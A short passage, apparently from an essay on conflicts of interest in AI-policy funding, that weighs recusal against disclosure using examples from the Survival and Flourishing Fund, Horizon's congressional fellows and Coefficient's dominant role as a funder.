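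Recusal, in which people with a conflict step aside, goes further than disclosure because it takes the decision away from them. It works best when others can take their place. The Survival and Flourishing Fund can exclude half its recommenders from a decision about Lightcone and leave it to the other half. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight wanted congressional fellows to stay away from issues that their funder has an interest in. Applied to Horizon, that rule would keep AI experts from working on AI, and congressional offices would have to find the expertise elsewhere. Coefficient would be even harder to replace, because it directs most of the field's money.
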